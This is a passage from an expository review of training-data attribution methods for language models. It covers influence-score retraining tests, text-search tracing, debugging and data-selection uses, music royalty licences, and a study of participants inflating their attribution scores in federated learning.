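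Many of the apparent mistakes were related to the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but still shows agreement between "boy" and "his". For "anymore", the list included sentences with a negation but no word like "anymore", and sentences with such a word but no negation. In a hand-checked sample for the question pattern, the filter caught only 62% of the true cases, so a few of the sentences counted as mistakes probably did contain the pattern.

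For "himself" and "anymore", the ranking's precision was much lower without the incorrect sentence to subtract. This is a problem for open-ended outputs such as essays, which have no obvious incorrect version.

### Training with and without a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the same experiment with facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The model chose among an average of 32 candidate answers, and they counted it as knowing a fact only if it preferred the right answer in three different wordings. They considered only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences.

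For each fact that the fully trained model knew, they removed every sentence containing both names. They also removed sentences containing just one name, unless that name appeared in at least 30,000 sentences. They did this for a model trained on Common Corpus, a large collection of openly licensed text, and another trained on Wikipedia.

| | Common Corpus (601 facts) | Wikipedia (3,221 facts) |
|---|---|---|
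| Known with all the data | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Known after the removal | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts lost | 52 of 113 | 261 of 659 |
| Facts gained | 30 | 158 |
| Highest top-ten precision of any method | 35% | 26% |

Accuracy fell by less than four points in both cases, but this understates the change because gains partly offset the losses. The Wikipedia model lost 40% of the facts it had known. Some of the gains probably came from removing competing answers from the training data. With most mentions of Warsaw gone, for instance, the model may stop giving it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Other gains may be due to chance, since the two models saw their data in different orders and the researchers trained only one of each.

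The remaining 60% of the known facts survived without the sentences that most obviously taught them. The filter may have missed some sentences that referred to a person or place unusually, but the highest-ranked sentences suggest another explanation. For the Wikipedia model, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten contained both names, while 66% contained just one. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", most of which contained one of the right names. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to dividing by gradient length, which favours short texts. A few of the other sentences expressed the right relation between the wrong things, such as a different country and its capital.

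### Stating a fact and causing an answer

A training sentence that mentions Buenos Aires but not a particular person can still help a model name the city as that person's birthplace. Suppose the model scores each city by adding two amounts, one that rises with how often it has seen the city's name and one for the city's link to the person. In an example with invented numbers, Buenos Aires gets 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 and Montevideo, the next-highest city, gets 1.8 + 0 = 1.8, so the model correctly answers Buenos Aires.

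Removing the person's biography takes away the 0.5, so Montevideo wins. Removing enough unrelated mentions of Buenos Aires to lower its general amount from 1.5 to 1.2 also makes Montevideo win, by 1.8 to 1.7. The unrelated mentions therefore helped cause the answer, although none of them states the fact.

Now suppose Montevideo's general amount is only 1.4. Without the biography, Buenos Aires still scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4, so the model would have given the same answer even though the biography states the fact. A measurement based on log-probability would still give the biography some credit, because the right answer would have been less probable without it.

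This makes a low rate of supporting documents, like the one Ruis and colleagues found, hard to interpret. The method may have failed, or the answers may have depended on other documents. For the same reason, a list full of supporting documents doesn't prove that the answers depended on them.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, suggest testing attribution on grammar instead of facts. When a high-scoring document doesn't state the fact in question, researchers have no good theory of whether it should have influenced the output. Linguists have detailed theories of how grammatical patterns relate to each other, so with grammar researchers can at least ask whether a surprising result makes sense.

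### Removing 60,000 influential sentences

Dai and colleagues used 15 grammatical patterns, again with fixed pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. They trained five language models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. The models differed only in their starting parameters. They ran the following experiment for each model and pattern.

1. Use EK-FAC to score every training sentence for its effect on the model's preference for the correct sentences.
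2. Discard the sentences that contain the pattern itself, using hand-written rules.
3. Remove the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that are left, about 2.5% of the corpus.
4. Retrain from the same starting parameters, with the remaining data in the same order.
5. Test the new model on pairs that played no part in the scoring.

They repeated the last three steps with 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and with the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. For the five patterns common enough, they also removed 60,000 random sentences that contained the pattern. In all, they trained 275 models, which took about 5,700 hours on H100 processors. Computing the influence scores had taken 190 hours on a less powerful processor.

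For every pattern and every model, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table gives the average accuracy over the five models for some of the patterns.

| Pattern | All data | Random removed | Influential removed | BM25's choice removed | Pattern itself removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
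| Plural subjects and their verbs | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| Passives | 86.9% | 86.6% | 80.8% | 86.5% | 84.0% |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| "More than" and "at least" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 40.1% | 74.3% | 71.3% |
| "Only" with words like "ever" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% | 82.4% | not tested |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 58.7% | not tested |

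This is strong evidence that the scores find sentences that matter. BM25's sentences shared about twice as many query words as the influential ones by its own measure, but removing them usually did little. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern also lowered accuracy mostly on that pattern, by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points on other patterns.

The influential sentences often had part of the missing structure. For pairs with sentences like "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive pronoun but no relative clause. For the 11 patterns where the comparison was possible, the influential sentences met the rules' structural conditions between 1.3 and 62 times as often as random ones.

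The comparison doesn't show that a model learns a pattern better from sentences without it than from sentences with it, because it sets the 60,000 *highest-scoring* sentences without the pattern against 60,000 *random* sentences with it. The random removal also left between 13% and 87% of the sentences with the pattern in the training data. Sentences with the pattern were often common at the very top of the full ranking. For "there are", they made up 90% of the top 100 but only 15% of the top 60,000.

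The result is also harder to interpret because accuracy on the "herself" pairs fell to 6.3%, whereas a model that had merely lost the rule would choose correctly about half the time. The retrained models had learned to prefer the wrong sentence, probably because the method removes sentences that favour the right choice and leaves those that favour the wrong one. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for patterns the models had barely learned, the removal may only have changed how the models reacted to the wording of the test sentences.

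The experiment also tests large groups, not individual sentences. For two patterns, removing only the top 20,000 sentences caused about 60% of the accuracy loss from removing all 60,000. The ranking therefore places the more important sentences nearer the top, at least on this coarse scale. Dai and colleagues say their test doesn't show whether the scores predict the size of an effect.

### Searching for similar text

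Text search needs no gradients, so it can cover far more data. OLMoTrace does this for OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public. It searches several trillion tokens of training data for passages that match part of a response word for word. It retrieves the matching documents fast enough for interactive use, then ranks them with BM25.

An exact match proves that the model's training data contained those words, but not that the output depended on that document. A stock phrase may occur in thousands of other documents, and the model might have written the sentence without any of them. OLMoTrace also can't find a document that taught the model the same idea in different words.

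Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a fact, although TrackStar was designed to find the passages that influenced the answer. BM25 also did well on the CATT benchmark, but in Dai and colleagues' experiment the sentences it selected were hardly more important than random ones. Word overlap, which BM25 measures, is a good way to find a source for a claim but a poor guide to influence when a model can learn a skill from many different sentences.

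Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, measured how far influence and similarity rankings agree for free-form responses. They wrote 100 prompts with the help of a language model and generated responses with six other small language models. For each response, they ranked 100,000 documents by similarity, using BM25, and by influence, using EK-FAC.

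For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11 documents on average. That is far more than the roughly 0.1 expected by chance, but most of the documents on each list were different. When Anders and colleagues used plain gradient comparisons instead of EK-FAC, the overlap fell to about one document. Agreement varied widely between prompts, from almost complete to none.

BM25 and EK-FAC can disagree for good reasons. For a response about opening locked doors, BM25 ranked an irrelevant document about Scrum, a method of managing software projects, third, while EK-FAC ranked it 9,772nd. Other disagreements are harder to judge because Anders and colleagues didn't retrain any models and had no independent record of what had influenced each response. They also ranked documents by the absolute value of the influence score, so a document that made the response *less* likely could appear near the top.

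They suggest using BM25 to choose candidates and then ranking those candidates by influence. This would save a lot of computation, since EK-FAC took about an hour on 16 processors for each prompt. But only 28% of the documents in EK-FAC's top 100 were in BM25's top 1,000, so ranking only those 1,000 by influence would miss the other 72%.

### The missing test on free-form outputs

The tests with the best causal evidence all used fixed texts. Quirke and colleagues used existing passages, Dai and colleagues used sentence pairs, and Sindlinger and colleagues used sentence pairs and multiple-choice facts. Anders and colleagues used free-form responses but did not retrain. Among the text experiments described so far, Berdoz and colleagues' check of DABGO comes closest to combining free-form responses with retraining, but it covered only four generated texts.

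A larger test would take a lot of compute but is feasible. One could generate 100 responses and, for each, retrain without the documents that an influence method ranks highest. Doing the same with BM25 and with random documents would bring the total to 300 runs. At the 23 hours that a typical run took Dai and colleagues, this comes to 6,900 H100-hours, slightly more than they used. But their models have only 67 million parameters, too few to write a good essay. Each removal would also have to be large enough for its effect to stand out from the noise between runs, so a single seed per response might not show whether the top ten documents mattered.

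## Which uses can bear the present errors?

A wrong influence score does little harm if the person using it soon discovers the error. An engineer looking for the cause of a fault can change the suspect data, train again and see whether the fault goes away. A developer choosing training data can compare the resulting model with one trained on other data. A songwriter who is paid 0.3% of the income from a generated song because of her influence score cannot check that score, because nobody will retrain the model without her songs.

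### Finding the data behind a fault

Debugging requires only a short list that includes at least one useful example. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", about three of K-FAC's top ten examples were relevant. An engineer can read all ten and test those three.

A ranking that fails its first test can still lead to a better method. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then scored single tokens, subtracted the influence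 on non-toxic text, and penalised dense clusters of high-scoring tokens during pretraining. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters.

In a September 2026 study of refusals, Luo and colleagues found that replacing an example's response can also reveal more than deleting the example. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer after the researchers replaced 2.5% of the fine-tuning responses with refusals.

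| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

In three of the four models, rewriting worked best on the examples scored as harming the behaviour. Many of these probably contained attempts to answer unanswerable questions, so replacing those attempts with refusals made the biggest difference to what the model learned from them. Ranking examples by the size of the score and ignoring its sign also worked well on the one model where Luo and colleagues tried it. Someone who only wants to know which examples to edit can therefore tolerate even scores with the wrong sign.

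Rewriting has side effects. In OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 77% to about 70%. The side effects were larger when Luo and colleagues tried the same approach on dangerous requests. Rewriting the "helpful" examples as refusals raised the model's score on one set of harmful requests from 0.79 to 0.88, but lowered its score on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 0.52 to 0.25. Rewriting them to encourage compliance lowered the score on harmful requests to 0.33, but rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.35, so the ranking made almost no difference on that test.

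Debugging and understanding models may also be where attribution matters most for AI safety, according to a June 2024 assessment based on research commissioned by the Future of Life Foundation. The assessment was much less optimistic about public uses such as royalties and outside audits, partly because developers have strong reasons to keep their training data secret. It also warned that better attribution could speed up AI development in general and so increase the risks. These opinions are the writers' own, not the foundation's, and they predate most of the retraining evidence. The assessment forecast efficient and accurate attribution for the largest models within two to five years. The early end of that range has passed, and the retraining checks described so far stop at models with about 8 billion parameters.

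### Choosing training data

A developer choosing training data can tolerate errors about single documents if the ranking of groups of documents is roughly right. A harder problem is that influence scores measure a document's past effect, which may differ from its effect in the next stage of training. A document that once helped the model learn an important fact may add nothing because the model has already learned it, while an advanced text that once had no effect may become useful. Matlin and colleagues therefore define the value of a change in the data relative to the model's current state, the rest of the data and the remaining training budget.

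They argue that attribution should be used to discover properties of useful data. A ranking of documents applies to one run, whereas a property, such as a certain structure of argument, could be used as a filter for other corpora and later models. After finding a plausible property, a developer still has to show that it predicts results on new data, and that changing the data accordingly improves the model without damaging its other abilities or its safety.

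Under Matlin and colleagues' proposal, the resulting filter must beat simpler ones, such as a quality classifier or a rule based on how predictable a text is, on a new corpus and with the same total computation, including the search for the property. If the search takes as much computation as 40% of a training run, the competing method may use that amount to train on more text or try other mixtures. If the filter worked for ten runs, the search would average only 4% per run, so it matters whether the property carries over.

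Their paper reports no new experiments, and the existing evidence is discouraging. In the DATE-LM benchmark, selecting pretraining data by gradient similarity took far more computation than random selection and did no better than a small classifier. Coalson and colleagues' result doesn't meet the condition either, because their larger models used the same corpus and the same selected tokens, and because it is unclear whether a toxicity classifier that needs little computation would have done as well. Still, a developer who tries attribution here risks only some computation, and can judge from the comparison whether it was worthwhile.

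### From scores to shares

Payment depends on the size of each share. If every score were too small by the same factor, the shares would still be right. But influence scores can be negative, and there is no obvious way to turn a negative score into money. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 from the earlier example have exact influence scores that add up to zero, so we can't calculate shares by dividing each score by the total. The table shows three possible rules for turning scores into payments.

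| Number | Influence score | Count negative scores as zero | Ignore the signs | Subtract the lowest score from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | −2/3 | 0% | 17% | 8% |
| 3 | −1/3 | 0% | 8% | 17% |
| 10 | +2 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

Depending on the rule, the largest contributor gets between half and all of the money, and two of the rules rank the other three contributors in opposite orders. More accurate scores would not settle which rule is fair. The Shapley value makes the shares add up, but it rewards duplication. Actual scores can also be unstable. Rankings of individual training blocks can have almost no correlation between seeds, so two musicians could swap incomes because a developer trained the same model again.

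### Agreeing on what to pay for

Wührl and colleagues conclude that no single attribution method can serve everyone, because contributors want different things. A novelist may want money, while an academic may be content with a citation. Their framework has three steps:

1. Identify the use of the model and the people it affects.
2. Negotiate what attribution should achieve, such as a split of revenue.
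3. Agree on what to attribute (claims, characters or style, for example), how to establish the link, and which sources to show first.

The link can be based on resemblance, on causal influence, or on the developer's use of the work. Use is the easiest to establish if the developer cooperates, and it can support a flat licence fee without any influence scores. Wührl and colleagues suggest crediting the oldest of several matching sources, to discourage people from flooding the corpus with copies.

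The paper illustrates the framework with a deal between ProRata, which runs an "answer engine", and an organisation representing 99% of the Danish news industry. The service retrieves articles when it answers, so it can identify which ones it was given. On its website, ProRata promises content partners half of the revenue, but the financial terms of the Danish deal are not public. The framework is untested, and the paper acknowledges that a negotiated result may reflect the parties' power as much as their interests.

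### Music licences that use attribution

Music companies have gone further towards paying according to influence. In September 2025, STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters, announced a licence with the start-up Songfox on behalf of 100,000 members. Desmarais (2025) reported that Songfox would use technology from the company Sureel to trace generated songs back to human works.

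STIM's *License for AI services* requires an approved provider to report which recordings influenced the generated music and to what extent. According to STIM, all licensed works share the payment for training equally, while the payment for generated music is divided according to attribution. Where attribution is unreliable, STIM falls back on how the service used the works in its training data. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and will initially collect monthly analyses to evaluate it.

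These terms disclose where the money goes, but not how anyone calculates the influence. Sureel writes, in an undated description of its system for images, that it observes each artist's influence during training, analyses each new prompt, and tunes the results to match human perception. That last aim is different from predicting what retraining would do. An outsider couldn't use such a description to check a percentage.

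The provider's independence is another concern. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* describes neutral, third-party attribution as mandatory and Sureel as the preferred provider. Warner Music Group (2026) announced in June that it had agreed to buy Sureel, which it said would continue as a standalone platform. Warner owns recordings and over a million song copyrights, so it could benefit from the shares its own subsidiary calculates. When Sureel made a deal with the distributor Symphonic the next month, the companies named no participating AI developers and gave no revenue terms, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG's Sureel teams up with Symphonic*.

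SOCAN, the Canadian royalty society, approved a different provider, Musical AI, in July 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Canada’s SOCAN names Musical AI as its attribution partner* reports that Musical AI estimates what proportion of a generated track comes from particular recordings and compositions. SOCAN and Musical AI are still exploring how to apply this in Canada. Other companies avoid the problem by paying contributors in proportion to how much of the dataset they supplied. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* lists LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide among them.

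Published research offers these schemes limited support. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes royalties based on causal influence, modelled on YouTube's system for identifying copyrighted videos, but notes that measuring this influence directly would require retraining on subsets of the data. Sony's researchers have tested attribution by forgetting on a music generator. Complete Music Update (2026) described a "fairly big" gap between a newspaper headline about that work and what the paper demonstrates.

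### Raising one's own score

Once scores determine income, contributors have a reason to manipulate them. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests such manipulation among organisations that train an image classifier together without sharing their data. In each round, every participant trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends the change in parameters to a server, which averages the changes. The server also scores how much each participant improves the model, using a version of the Shapley value.

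In the main tests, the lowest-scoring of ten participants cheated. It generated a small batch of artificial images, labelled with classes that were rare or missing in its own data, and adjusted them so that training on them would push the model in about the direction it was already moving, and by a similar amount. It then mixed them with its real images and trained as usual.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the cheating participant's share rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, which moved it from last place to second. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, it finished between second and seventh. A standard defence that discards unusual updates caught it less often than random guessing would. Participants that already had high scores gained little or nothing.

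Gao and colleagues conclude that the cheat inflates its score without harming the model. Their figures are less clear, since accuracy fell in six of the nine cases, by up to 4.4 percentage points. In another case it rose by seven points, which suggests that the artificial images sometimes helped. The generator had been trained on the same kind of images, so its output may have contained real information about the missing classes, and the cheat may have deserved part of the extra credit. The experiment shows that a server can't rely on accuracy or on unusual updates to detect manipulation, but it doesn't show how easily a musician could manipulate the scores for generated songs.

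### Recording sources during training

A developer could instead train the model to cite its sources. In source-aware training, each document carries an identifier, and the model learns to give the identifier along with the answer, so no search through the corpus is needed. But the model predicts the identifier as it predicts any other text, so the citation may be wrong. Even a correct citation doesn't prove that the answer depended on the document.

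Wührl and colleagues describe a design that separates the sources more firmly by training a different part of the network, called an expert, on each owner's data. A router sets how much each expert contributes to an output, and those amounts can serve as attribution scores for whole datasets. In principle, one could also switch off an owner's expert and see how the output changes, without retraining. The developer has to choose this design before training, and it doesn't show which of an owner's documents mattered.

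### Whether to pay by imperfect scores now

The best argument for paying by imperfect scores is that every alternative also assumes something about influence. Paying nothing treats every contribution as worthless, and equal shares treat all works as equally important. Venable (2026), a law firm, argues that attribution need only be fit for its purpose, and points out that existing royalty systems work despite their imperfections. Contributors who wait for exact scores may wait for years while the services earn money from their work.

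How good the scores must be depends on how a scheme uses them. Suppose that payments by score have the same average and spread as the payments that exact influence would give, and a correlation of r with them. Measured against the error of equal shares, the average squared error is

2 × (1 − r) for payments by score alone

1 − r² for a mixture with weight r on the scores and 1 − r on equal shares

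With a correlation of 0.3, paying by score alone is 40% worse than paying everyone the same, while mixing the two is 9% better. Paying by score alone is better than paying equally only if the correlation is above 0.5. A scheme like STIM's, which divides part of the money equally, is therefore more sensible than one that relies entirely on scores.

The first objection is that nobody knows this correlation for a commercial music or language model. A European Parliament briefing (2025) describes the link between an output and its training data as not directly traceable. That claim is too strong for small models whose developers saved the training run, but no public test contradicts it for commercial models. Another objection is that a precise percentage would make a rough guess look more reliable than it is, and contributors couldn't contest it without access to the model and the data. Contributors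 who learned to manipulate the scores would also take money from the rest.

These objections seem to rule out paying for individual works by score alone. They are weaker against using scores to set a small part of the payment for whole catalogues, because removing a catalogue can have a measurable effect. The provider could publish its method, train small models with and without each of several catalogues, and show contributors how well its scores predicted the difference.
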